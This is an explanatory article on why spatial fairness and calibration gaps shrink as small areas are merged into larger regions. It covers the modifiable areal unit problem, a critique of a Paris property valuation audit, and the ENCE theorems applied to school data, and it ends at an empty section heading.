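# Why fairness and calibration gaps shrink when small areas are merged into larger regions

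## Measuring fairness and calibration by place

A fairness audit checks whether a predictive model's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Auditors usually define the groups by characteristics such as race or sex, but they can also define them by place and treat the residents of each district as a group. Suppose a model estimates that homes in two districts of a city will sell for 10,000 euros per square metre. They actually sell for 10,500 in the first district and 9,500 in the second, and the same number are sold in each. The average error across both districts is zero, but owners in the first district who trust the estimate ask about 5% too little. *Geospatial Disparities* (Fernandes Machado, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a study of property valuations in Paris, gives a reason to take such errors seriously: people tend to anchor later decisions on the first figure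 they see.

An auditor who measures the two districts separately finds the error at once. One who merges them finds nothing.

### Places as groups

A *spatial unit* is the smallest area for which the auditor has data. A *region* is one or more adjoining spatial units that the auditor treats as a single group, and a *partition* is a division of the whole map into non-overlapping regions. Partition A is *coarser* than partition B, and B is *finer* than A, if each region of A is a union of regions of B.

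In Paris the spatial units are IRIS areas, which the French national statistics institute defines and which mostly have between 1,800 and 5,000 inhabitants. Each of the city's 20 administrative districts, the arrondissements, consists of between 14 and 96 whole IRIS areas, so the arrondissements form a coarser partition. Some partitions do not nest this way. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, reports that Washington, D.C., had 433 census block groups in 2000, nested inside 188 census tracts, and also had 27 zip code areas. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, points out that tracts and zip codes overlap without nesting, so neither is strictly coarser than the other, even though the zip code areas are much larger. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, use different terms, calling the whole division a "partitioning" and each region a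 "partition".

Grouping people by location is awkward. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Spatial Fairness* that race or gender has a limited number of values in most fairness research, whereas location can have thousands, and that space is continuous, so someone has to decide where each group ends. That decision is often made for reasons unrelated to the model. Fernandes Machado and colleagues observe, for instance, that statistical offices protect residents' anonymity by merging areas with too few observations. An auditor who uses such data has to work with the merged areas.

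To say that a model does badly in a region, the auditor also needs a *reference population* to compare the region with, usually the whole city or everyone outside the region. The *gap* is the difference between a rate in the region and the same rate in the reference population.

### Which rates to compare

Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $A$ the region. In the simplest case, the outcome and prediction are both yes or no. For example, $Y=1$ might mean that a loan applicant would repay, and $\hat Y=1$ that the model predicts repayment and the bank lends.

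*Demographic parity* holds when positive predictions are equally common everywhere:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1)\quad\text{for every region } a.$$

Statistical parity across places requires a bank, for example, to approve the same share of applicants in every neighbourhood. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives a small example of a violation. On a map of 52 people, 24 receive a positive decision, a rate of about 0.46, but the rate in one cluster is only 0.1, a gap of 0.36.

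In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. And even a perfectly accurate model violates it when true outcomes differ between groups. The second objection is decisive for property because prices differ between districts, and a model that put the same share of homes in the top price band everywhere would misprice many of them.

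Their alternative is to compare only people who have the same true outcome. The *true positive rate* of a region is the share of its actual positives that the model predicts to be positive:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,A=a).$$

If 100 applicants in a district would repay and the model approves 80 of them, the rate is 0.8. The false positive rate is the same quantity for people with $Y=0$, here the share of future defaulters whom the model approves. *Equalized odds* is the requirement that, among people with the same true outcome, predictions are distributed alike in every group. With yes-or-no outcomes, both rates must match:

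$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0,1 \text{ and every region } a.$$

A bank satisfies equalized odds if it approves 80% of future repayers and 10% of future defaulters in every district, even if the numbers of repayers and defaulters differ between districts. A model that is always right also satisfies it.

Sale prices are not yes-or-no outcomes, so Fernandes Machado and colleagues sort them into five bands, each with a fifth of the sales, and look at how often the model puts a home from band $k'$ into band $k$. Their measure of unfairness is the largest difference from the city as a whole:

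$$U_{EO}=\max_{a,\,k,\,k'}\left|P(\hat Y=k\mid Y=k',\,A=a)-P(\hat Y=k\mid Y=k')\right|.$$

Suppose the model places 70% of the city's top-band homes in the top band, but only 45% of those in one district. That district then scores at least 0.25. With five bands, each region has up to 25 such differences and its score is the largest of them, so a handful of unusual sales in a band with few homes can determine the score.

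### Calibration

Many models attach a probability to each prediction, and an auditor can check whether those probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives for $Y=1$. The model is *calibrated within a group* if

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,A=a)=s\quad\text{for every score } s.$$

When a lending model is calibrated in a district, 80% of the applicants there to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. When a model predicts a price instead of a probability, calibration means that homes with a given valuation sell for that amount on average. The valuation model at the start of this section is calibrated over its two districts together, since the homes it values at 10,000 euros sell for 10,000 on average, but it is not calibrated in either district alone.

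Real data seldom contain enough cases with exactly the same score to test this directly, so auditors sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $b$ they compute the average stated confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$, and the observed frequency with which the predictions came true, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the two, with each bin weighted by its share $n_b/n$ of the predictions:

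$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins of 50. In the first bin, the average confidence is 0.6 and 70% of the predictions are right. In the second, the average confidence is 0.9 and 80% are right. The ECE is 0.1, although confidence and accuracy both average 0.75 over the whole set, because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so one bin's underconfidence can't offset the other's overconfidence. Errors within a single bin can still offset each other, so a bin that mixes two districts can look well calibrated even when the model is miscalibrated in both.

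With more than two possible outcomes, as with the Paris price bands, the confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any band, and the accuracy is the share of homes for which that band was right. Fernandes Machado and colleagues place the bin edges at quantiles so that the bins hold similar numbers of sales. They can compute the ECE for any region with enough sales to fill the bins.

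The ECE compares a region's predictions with that region's own outcomes, so it needs no reference population, whereas an equalized-odds gap always depends on which population the region is compared with. Except in very constrained cases, no model can both be calibrated within every group and satisfy equalized odds, so an auditor cannot expect both measures to reach zero.

### The choice of comparison

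Auditors have not settled on which population to compare an area with, and a single paper may use two. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compare each arrondissement with the whole of Paris when they measure equalized odds, but compare the 12th arrondissement with the rest of the city when they correct the model's predictions. The scanning method of Sacharidis and colleagues (2023) also compares the inside of a region with the outside, according to Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. The original definition of equalized odds compares one group directly with another, which means comparing two regions when the groups are regions. Xie and colleagues measure how far each region lies from the average over all regions.

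The same predictions give different gaps depending on whether a region is compared with its whole city or with everyone outside the region. The whole city includes the region, so the first method partly compares the region with itself, and this overlap grows with the region's size.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers knew that statistics depend on how areas are grouped long before anyone audited an algorithm. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) traces the history back to Gehlke and Biehl, who found in 1934 that correlations between census variables grew stronger as they merged neighbouring tracts. In 1979 Openshaw and Taylor grouped the same counties in many different ways, got widely different correlations, and named the difficulty the *modifiable areal unit problem*. The units are modifiable because their boundaries could have been drawn elsewhere. Openshaw's 1984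 monograph treated the problem's two parts systematically. The *scale effect* is the change in a statistic when an analyst groups the same data into larger or smaller regions. The *boundary effect*, which geographers call the zoning effect, is the change when the analyst keeps the regions the same size but draws them differently.

The scale effect comes from averaging. As Wong explains, merging neighbouring units would change nothing if they all had the same value, but neighbours are rarely identical, so the merged region takes a value somewhere in between. In Washington, the standard deviation of the non-white share of the population fell from 0.3436 across block groups to 0.3270 across the larger tracts. In Mennis's maps of south-eastern Pennsylvania, no county is more than 12% Hispanic, but the census tract map shows the Hispanic population concentrated in north-eastern Philadelphia and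 the south of Chester County, with few Hispanic residents elsewhere in those counties.

Merging thus tends to raise correlations and reduce differences between places. In Wong's data, the correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents rises from 0.2800 for block groups to 0.3247 for tracts. A correlation measures how two variables move together relative to how much each varies, so it can rise when averaging removes local variation. A fairness gap is part of that local variation, so it tends to shrink.

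The boundary effect has no usual direction. Xie and colleagues use the example of a model that is right about everyone in the left half of a square map and wrong about everyone in the right half. If the map is divided into left and right halves, the two regions have accuracies of 100% and 0%. If it is divided into top and bottom halves, both have 50%. Huang simulated data in which two variables have a correlation of 0.35 at the finest scale, then grouped the same 400 units into 20 connected regions in different ways and obtained correlations from −0.95 to +1.00. Huang also proved that, where an analyst can divide the map as finely as desired, the only statistics that no redrawing can alter are functions of the overall mean. An auditor's choice of partition therefore doesn't affect the model's average error over the city, but it can change any measure of how the error varies between regions.

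Both effects also apply to fairness scores, as *B-Fair* (2026) points out, and someone who chooses the partition after seeing the errors can choose one that makes the model look fairer. Computer scientists use the term "fairness gerrymandering" when a model passes a fairness check on the groups tested but fails on subgroups built from them. Awareness of the problem is low even outside machine learning. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* cites a review in which only about 1% of publications with spatially aggregated data acknowledged it.

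### Places and demographic groups

An auditor may want to know whether a model treats places differently, or whether it treats demographic groups differently, either within the same place or across the city. The answers can differ. A valuation model could have the same error rates in every district but undervalue the homes of one ethnic group within each. It could also treat all neighbours alike but undervalue the districts where most of that group lives. ProPublica's findings on car insurance, which Saxena and colleagues cite, resemble the second case. Drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid higher premiums than drivers of the same risk in mostly white ones.

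Saxena and colleagues criticise much existing work, including that of Sacharidis and of Xie, for considering only location. In the United States, a decision based on location is not by itself unlawful, and researchers have seldom tested whether making a model treat places more evenly helps the protected groups that motivated the work. This limits what a regional gap can prove about discrimination, but the gap is still useful to measure because owners in an undervalued district lose money whoever they are.

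Some differences between places are also legitimate. Jafta and colleagues contrast flood insurance, where a wet valley and a desert ought to have different premiums, with a credit score that drops because the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood. In their simulations, an audit that made no allowance for legitimate clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems, when it was meant to flag 5%. They argue that a regulator cannot tell from outcome data which differences are legitimate, and so has to declare which ones are before looking at the results.

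Equalized odds and calibration avoid part of this difficulty for property because they compare each valuation with an actual sale. Repeatedly failing to identify a district's expensive homes is therefore evidence against the model, while high prices alone are not. This works only if the sale price is a fair standard, and Saxena and colleagues cite research finding that houses in majority-white neighbourhoods of the United States sold for significantly more than similar houses in majority-Black ones. A model that reproduced those prices exactly would show no gap despite this disparity.

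## The Paris property valuation study

Fernandes Machado and colleagues released their study in January 2024 as a working paper, with an online book containing the code. They wanted to know how an audit's results change when the auditor groups the same property sales into larger regions. To find out, they compared sale prices in Paris with valuations by Meilleurs Agents, a French property platform that runs a free automatic valuation service. They had each home's valuation, sale price, floor area and approximate location, but not the valuation model or its training data. They consider the model well calibrated and were not trying to find fault with the company.

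The Paris property valuation study found that both the equalized-odds gap and the calibration error fall as regions grow. However, its code does not compute equalized odds as the paper defines it, and the difference is large enough to change what the fall in that gap means.

### Sales, price bands and confidence scores

According to *Data*, the online book's chapter on the dataset, the researchers started with 25,675 sales from 2019 in the Paris metropolitan area, 11,906 of them in the city. They dropped mainly commercial areas and homes that sold for more than 20,000 euros per square metre. That left about 11,500 sales in 878 IRIS areas, an average of 13 per area.

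On average, the valuations were only 203 euros per square metre below sale prices, against a median price of 10,388 euros. Individual errors were larger, with an average size of 1,179 euros. The model slightly overvalued the cheapest homes and slightly undervalued the most expensive ones.

The boundaries between the five price bands are at about 8,893, 9,942, 10,830 and 12,123 euros. The three middle bands are only 900 to 1,300 euros wide, so an average-sized error can often put a home in the wrong band. *Mitigation*, the chapter on correcting the predictions, reports that the model picks the right band for 46% of homes. Random guessing would be right for about 20%.

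ECE requires a confidence for each prediction. The researchers had only prices, so they constructed one. They measured the distance $d_k$ from the valuation to the midpoint of each band $k$, counted in band widths, and turned the five distances into scores that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{-d_j}}.$$

One home, for example, was valued at 9,227 euros, which is in the second band, 0.18 band widths from the midpoint. Its scores for the five bands are 0.25, 0.48, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02, so the confidence is 0.48.

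This rule doesn't account for how reliable a valuation is, and it keeps every home's confidence score between about 0.35 and 0.64. The model is right 46% of the time, so its overall accuracy is unlikely to be far from scores in that range. A low ECE for the whole city therefore partly reflects how the researchers built the scores.

### Results by arrondissement

The researchers computed both measures for each of the 20 arrondissements. The price column comes from *Neighborhood-Based Smoothing*, another chapter of the online book. Each price is the average of the median prices per square metre in the arrondissement's IRIS areas.

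| Arrondissement | Price level (euros) | Equalized-odds gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,252 | 0.637 | 0.126 |
| 7th | 14,234 | 0.625 | 0.170 |
| 4th | 13,217 | 0.469 | 0.116 |
| 19th | 8,334 | 0.396 | 0.078 |
| 3rd | 12,526 | 0.319 | 0.126 |
| 1st | 12,696 | 0.301 | 0.188 |
| 5th | 12,658 | 0.280 | 0.131 |
| 20th | 8,663 | 0.242 | 0.088 |
| 13th | 9,000 | 0.177 | 0.052 |
| 2nd | 11,724 | 0.146 | 0.097 |
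| 18th | 9,502 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| 8th | 12,088 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| 9th | 11,237 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| 12th | 9,700 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| 10th | 10,115 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| 11th | 10,272 | 0.108 | 0.136 |
| 16th | 11,245 | 0.107 | 0.055 |
| 17th | 10,845 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| 15th | 10,283 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 14th | 10,301 | 0.070 | 0.089 |

The ECE is 0.028 for the whole city and higher in every arrondissement, ranging from 0.029 in the 18th to 0.188 in the 1st. The equalized-odds gap ranges from 0.070 in the 14th to 0.637 in the 6th.

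The researchers give no uncertainty intervals for these figures, some of which rest on few sales. The 7th arrondissement had 327, or about 65 for each of the five confidence bins. The researchers link better calibration partly to the number of sales, but chance alone would produce such a pattern, because ECE counts random deviations in either direction as error and these tend to be larger when there are fewer sales. ECEs are also hard to compare across arrondissements because the code redraws the price bands from each arrondissement's own sales before calculating the error.

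Equalized-odds gaps are generally larger in arrondissements whose prices are further from the city's median. Ranking all 20 by gap gives almost the same order as ranking them by distance from the median price, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The 6th and 7th are the most expensive and have the largest gaps, while the 14th and 15th are closest to the median and have the smallest. The 19th is the cheapest and has the fourth-largest gap. The code suggests a simpler explanation for this pattern than the model making more mistakes on unusually cheap or expensive homes.

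### What the code measures

Equalized odds compares only homes in the same true band, so each rate should be a share of the homes in that band. The code in *Fairness*, the chapter that produced these gaps, divides by all of the region's sales instead. For each region $a$ it computes

$$\max_{k,\,k'}\left|P(\hat Y=k,\,Y=k'\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=k,\,Y=k')\right|,$$

where $Y$ is the true band and $\hat Y$ the predicted one. This is the largest difference in how common any combination of true and predicted band is, so it depends on which homes sold in the region as well as on the model's errors.

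Suppose the model puts every home in Paris in the right band, and every home in one district is in the top band. The equalized-odds gap is zero, but the code would return 0.8, because correctly predicted top-band homes make up 100% of the district's sales and 20% of the city's.

The printed results confirm that the code works this way. Around Montmartre, the differences for homes in the lowest true band are 0.119, 0.046, 0.021, 0.0003 and 0.002. Under the paper's definition, these would be differences between two sets of shares that each add up to 1. The increases would have to cancel the decreases, so the largest difference could not exceed the other four combined. But the largest is 0.119, and the other four total only about 0.07.

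The gap of 0.637 in the 6th, the largest in the table, is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the 6th badly. The code can return that number only if at least 64% of the sales there share one combination of true and predicted band. Typical prices in the 6th are well above the top band's lower boundary, so that combination is almost certainly a top-band home that the model put in the top band. If so, the gap comes mostly from correct predictions.

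In the published definition, the researchers take the maximum over every band with at least one sale in the region, so a few sales in one band could determine the region's score.

### How the regions grow

To study regions of other sizes, the researchers started from a single IRIS area and repeatedly added neighbouring areas. They treated the map as a graph, with each area as a node and a link between any two areas that touch. They measured distance in steps on this graph because the largest IRIS areas are almost 100 times the size of the smallest. A fixed radius in metres would take in many areas in one part of the city and very few in another.

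The *adjacency matrix* $V$ records the links. Its entry $V_{ij}$ is 1 if areas $i$ and $j$ touch and 0 otherwise, and the code counts each area as touching itself. For four areas A, B, C and D in a row,

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
V^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&1\\1&2&3&2\\0&1&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of $V^2$ is the number of two-step routes between two areas. The first row shows that two steps from A can reach A, B and C, but not D. Multiplying by $V$ again adds a third step, which reaches D. In general, the non-zero entries in row $i$ of $V^m$ mark every area within $m$ steps of area $i$, and these areas form its level-$m$ region.

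The full matrix for Paris has 987 rows. The researchers added the Seine to the map because they could not find neighbours properly without it. A level-one region contains just under eight areas on average, including the starting one, and roughly 90 sales.

The researchers grew regions from two starting points. One was Champ-de-Mars, in the expensive 7th arrondissement. They called the other Montmartre, though its official code places it in the 9th arrondissement and the hill of Montmartre is in the 18th. At each level from one to nine, they pooled all the sales in the region and recalculated both measures.

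| Level | Champ-de-Mars, equalized-odds gap | Champ-de-Mars, ECE | Montmartre, equalized-odds gap | Montmartre, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.047 | 0.106 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.158 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
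| 8 | 0.133 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.044 |

### What the falling curves show

Fernandes Machado and colleagues say that both measures tend towards zero as areas are merged, and they connect this with gerrymandering. They conclude that an auditor who measures a model only over large regions will get results that do not represent the smaller areas inside them, especially areas like Champ-de-Mars.

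The fall in the equalized-odds column is poor support for this, because the column mostly tracks prices. The level-one region around Champ-de-Mars consists largely of top-band homes. As the region grows to include cheaper homes, its mix of prices approaches the city's, so the code's figure would fall even if the model never made a mistake. The demographic parity gaps in *Mitigation* also suggest this. They are calculated only from how often the model predicts each band, without the sale prices, yet around Champ-de-Mars they fall in nearly the same way, from 0.760 at level one to 0.345 at level three and 0.137 at level nine. Any gap measured against the whole of Paris must also reach zero once the region covers the entire city.

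The ECE column is better evidence because it compares predictions with outcomes in the same region. A region that grows to cover the city ends up with the city's ECE of 0.028, not zero. Champ-de-Mars reaches that value by level five and stays within 0.005 of it. Montmartre reaches 0.026 at level five but is back up to 0.044 at level nine.

Most of the fall happens while the regions are still small. A typical level-one region has only about 18 sales in each confidence bin, few enough for chance to produce large differences between confidence and accuracy. Without uncertainty intervals, readers cannot tell how much of Champ-de-Mars's fall from 0.159 to 0.029 comes from averaging out real local errors. Two starting points are also too few to show how common such falls are. The cleaned data include sales in 826 IRIS areas, and repeating the calculation from each would have given a distribution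 of curves.

The study's other evidence of local error is a map on which patches of overvaluation and undervaluation cross arrondissement boundaries. The researchers replaced each area's average relative error with a weighted average over nearby areas, giving less weight to those more steps away. This smoothing makes patterns easier to see, but it would also turn purely random errors into patches. The error sizes on the map are also unreliable, because the code in *Neighborhood-Based Smoothing* multiplies the errors by squared weights but divides by the sum of the unsquared weights, which pulls every value towards zero.

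Even if the code followed the definition of equalized odds, a low gap would not show that the valuations are good. As the researchers point out, random valuations also pass the test, because they have the same distribution for every true band in every district. Their plot includes a dashed line at 0.095 for a random model. The code in *Fairness* calculates this figure by comparing random citywide predictions with the real model's citywide predictions, not by measuring the random model's gap between places. It therefore means nothing in particular if a region falls below the line.

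### The correction for the 12th arrondissement

The researchers also show how an auditor could adjust a model's predictions without access to the model. In their example, the 12th arrondissement, the model undervalued about 60% of the homes. They do not give the citywide share, which may also be above half because the valuations are slightly too low on average.

The method shifts the score of each price band by a fixed amount, in opposite directions inside and outside the 12th arrondissement, then assigns each home to the band with the highest score. An optimisation procedure chooses the shifts to lose as little accuracy as possible while enforcing demographic parity, which means that the model predicts each band equally often in the 12th and in the rest of Paris. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.173 to 0.004, and the share of homes assigned to the right band fell from 46.3% to 45.7%.

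Homes in the 12th are cheaper than the city's median, so meeting this target means valuing some of them above what they would sell for. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compare their maps before and after the correction and report that the most undervalued areas received the largest adjustments. But the parity condition applies only to the 12th as a whole, so it could hold even if the model overvalued one half and undervalued the other. The researchers did not measure whether the gaps between IRIS areas within the 12th had closed.

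The study presents the corrected scores as usable at any level of analysis. In the code, however, each region needs its own correction, and the study ran 20 of these separately. Some of them lowered accuracy considerably. Around Champ-de-Mars, reducing the level-one gap from 0.760 to 0.085 hardly lowered accuracy. At level eight the gap was only 0.174, but closing it reduced the share of homes in the right band from 46.3% to 37.4%, presumably because the larger region contains many more homes whose predictions have to change.

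## How opposite errors cancel, and how fast

When an auditor merges several districts into one region, the region's error is an average of the districts' errors. If the model is too generous in some districts and too strict in others, those errors partly or wholly cancel. Jafta and colleagues liken a single fairness score to the average temperature of a hospital where half the patients are freezing and half have a fever. Cancellation would shrink gaps even if the auditor had unlimited data. How much they shrink depends on which districts the auditor merges, and how fast depends on how similar the errors are in neighbouring districts.

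### An example with four districts

A hypothetical square city has four districts, with District 1 in the northwest, District 2 in the northeast, District 3 in the southwest and District 4 in the southeast. Each district has 100 loan applicants who would repay. A bank's model approves 90 of them in District 1, 50 in District 2, 80 in District 3 and 60 in District 4. That is 280 out of 400, so the citywide true positive rate is 0.70.

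| Partition | True positive rates | Gaps from the city | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four districts | 0.90, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 | +0.20, −0.20, +0.10, −0.10 | 0.15 |
| North and south | 0.70, 0.70 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| West and east | 0.85, 0.55 | +0.15, −0.15 | 0.15 |

If the auditor merges District 1 with District 2 and District 3 with District 4, every gap disappears. The bank approves 140 of 200 future repayers in the northern half and 140 of 200 in the southern half. Merging changes none of the bank's decisions, so a future repayer still has a 50% chance of approval in District 2 and a 90% chance in District 1.

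The same figures also illustrate calibration. Suppose that each district has 100 applicants, that a model gives each applicant a 0.70 chance of repaying, and that 90, 50, 80 and 60 of them repay in Districts 1 to 4. The model meets the strict definition of calibration across the city, because 70% of the people with a score of 0.70 repay, and it does so in the northern and southern halves too. But it is wrong in all four districts. For example, it overstates the risk of applicants in District 1 and understates it in District 2, where the bank loses money on loans that the model rated as fairly safe.

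To state the rule in general, let a region consist of $m$ parts, and let $d_j$ be the signed error of part $j$, positive in one direction and negative in the other. If $w_j$ is the part's share of the people in the region, the region's signed error is the weighted average $\sum_j w_j d_j$. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values:

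$$\Bigl|\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j d_j\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,|d_j|.$$

A region's gap equals the average of its parts' gaps only when no two parts have errors in opposite directions. In the western half of the city, Districts 1 and 3 both have rates above 0.70, so their errors don't cancel, and the region's gap is 0.15, the average of 0.20 and 0.10. In the northern half, the errors are equal and opposite, so the region's gap is zero.

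### Two theorems about calibration

Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, use the triangle inequality to prove two theorems about calibration. Their measure is the *expected neighbourhood calibration error* (ENCE), the population-weighted average, over regions, of the absolute difference between mean score and observed rate:

$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\sum_{a}\frac{n_a}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_a-\bar s_a\bigr|.$$

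Here $n_a$ is the number of people in region $a$, $\bar y_a$ is the share of them with a positive outcome, and $\bar s_a$ is their mean score. The formula resembles ECE's but groups people by place instead of by score. For the lending model that gives everyone a score of 0.70, ENCE is 0.15 over the four districts and zero over the northern and southern halves.

The first theorem is that ENCE can never be lower than the model's overall error, $|\bar y-\bar s|$, whatever the partition. To prove it, note that $n_a\bar y_a$ is the number of positive outcomes in region $a$ and $n_a\bar s_a$ is the sum of the scores there. Multiplying ENCE by $n$ therefore gives

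$$n\cdot\mathrm{ENCE}=\sum_{a}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in a}(y_i-s_i)\Bigr|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_{i}(y_i-s_i)\Bigr|=n\,\bigl|\bar y-\bar s\bigr|,$$

where $y_i$ and $s_i$ are the outcome and score of person $i$. The middle step is the triangle inequality again. Shaham and colleagues illustrate their measures with a map of 11 people, 7 of whom have positive outcomes, while their scores add up to only 5.2. The overall error is 1.8/11, or about 0.16, so no way of dividing that map can bring ENCE below 0.16.

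According to the second theorem, ENCE never falls when an auditor refines a partition, and so never rises when the auditor merges regions. Suppose the auditor splits one region into two parts and leaves the others alone. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the sums of $y_i-s_i$ in the two parts. Before the split, the region contributes $|D_1+D_2|$ to $n\cdot\mathrm{ENCE}$. Afterwards the parts contribute $|D_1|+|D_2|$, which is at least as much. Every finer partition comes from a series of such splits, so the theorem follows. The first theorem is the special case where the coarser partition has one region, the whole city.

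ENCE stays the same under a merger if no two parts of any merged region err in opposite directions, but the merger can still hide large local errors. Suppose a district with an error of 0.20 joins an equally large district with no error. The new region has an error of 0.10 spread over twice as many people, so ENCE does not change, but the largest error on the map has halved. An auditor who tracks both numbers can distinguish this dilution from cancellation, which always lowers ENCE.

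Opposite errors inside a region can also cancel in ENCE. If half the applicants in a district have a score of 0.90, the other half have a score of 0.50, and 70% of each half repay, then the mean score and the observed repayment rate are both 0.70. The district adds nothing to ENCE even though both scores are wrong by 0.20. To catch this, an auditor has to group people by score as well as by region.

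Both theorems assume that the scores stay fixed while the boundaries move, so they do not apply when developers retrain the model on the new regions, as Shaham and colleagues do with the fair KD-tree, their method for drawing boundaries. The theorems hold whatever causes the errors, including chance. In the finest partition, with one person in each region, ENCE is the average distance between a person's score and their outcome of 0 or 1. For the lending model that gives everyone 0.70, this distance is 0.30 for each of the 280 people who repay and 0.70 for each of the 120 who do not, so ENCE is 0.42. Even a model whose scores were exactly right in every district would have a large ENCE in this partition.

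### Schools in Los Angeles and Houston

Shaham and colleagues looked for hidden regional errors in high school data, using 1,153 records from Los Angeles and 966 from Houston. For each city, they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The model used inputs such as household income and family structure to predict whether a school's students averaged at least 22 on the ACT, a college admissions test. To measure overall calibration, the researchers divided the mean predicted probability by the observed rate. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio above 1 means the predictions are too high on average.

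| City | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.005 | 1.033 |
| Houston | 0.999 | 0.958 |

On test data, the scores were on average 3.3% too high in Los Angeles and 4.2% too low in Houston. The researchers repeated the measurement in each city's ten most populous zip codes and found severe errors in many of them. In the published version of *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2024), the chart axes for these zip codes run to a ratio of 3.5 for Los Angeles and 5 for Houston.

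The near-perfect training ratios are weaker evidence of a good model than they seem. The scores from an ordinary logistic regression with a constant term add up to the number of positive outcomes in the training data, unless the developer adds a penalty that pulls the constant away from its best value. The overall ratio is then 1 by construction. If the model is too optimistic about some training schools, it has to be too pessimistic about others by the same total amount, so the errors cancel across the whole city. The fitting procedure doesn't impose this balance within each zip code, so whether errors cancel there depends on chance and the quality of the inputs.

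Opposite errors can also cancel across groups that have nothing to do with place. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examines models that predict how much each person will benefit from an intervention. In one example, the predictions had no overall bias, yet they understated the benefit for the larger of two groups and overstated it for the smaller. According to the paper, this happens because training optimises the fit over all the data, so errors need not cancel within groups chosen afterwards.

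The zip code results are harder to interpret than the overall ones. A ratio exaggerates errors where positive outcomes are rare. If 5% of schools in a zip code reach the threshold and the mean score is 0.20, the ratio of the two is 4, although the difference is only 0.15. Shaham and colleagues use differences in ENCE because the ratio is undefined when a small neighbourhood has no positive outcomes. They also computed ECE for each zip code with 15 bins, but didn't report how many schools each zip code had. A zip code with 30 schools would have only about two per bin, too few for a reliable ECE. The results show that overall calibration can be good while measured errors in particular zip codes are large, but not how much of those errors would recur with new schools.

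### Weights for equalized odds

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome, so the weights change. The true positive rate of a merged region is

$$\mathrm{TPR}_R=\frac{\sum_j P_j\,\mathrm{TPR}_j}{\sum_j P_j},$$

where $P_j$ is the number of actual positives in part $j$. The four districts have 100 each, which is why a plain average gave the right answer. Now take two districts with 1,000 applicants each, and suppose that 900 would repay in one and only 100 in the other. If their true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.50, the merged rate is (810 + 50)/1,000 = 0.86. Weighting by applicants would wrongly give 0.70.

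For the false positive rate, the weights are the numbers of people with a negative outcome. A merger can therefore remove one kind of gap and leave the other. If the bank approved too many future defaulters in both northern districts and too few in both southern ones, merging the city into northern and southern halves would still cancel every gap in the true positive rate but leave gaps in the false positive rate. Each of the 25 differences for the five Paris price bands has its own average, weighted by the number of homes whose true price is in the relevant band.

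The average true positive rate gap can even rise after a merger if an auditor uses the wrong weights. Suppose two districts have 100 applicants each. The first has 90 future repayers and a gap of 0.40 from the city, and the second has 10 future repayers and no gap. Weighted by applicants, the average gap is 0.20. But the merged region has a gap of 0.36, because nine tenths of its future repayers live in the first district. Weighted by future repayers, the average is 0.36 both before and after the merger.

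The worst part of a region always has a gap at least as large as the region's own, however the auditor averages the regional scores, because a weighted average cannot lie further from zero than the most extreme value in it. This holds for each of the 25 differences, and therefore for the largest of them, which is the score in the published Paris definition. If the western half of the city has a gap of 0.15, the auditor knows that at least one district there has a gap of 0.15 or more. But district gaps in the northern half can be any size even if its overall gap is zero, as long as they cancel out.

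### When a larger region looks worse

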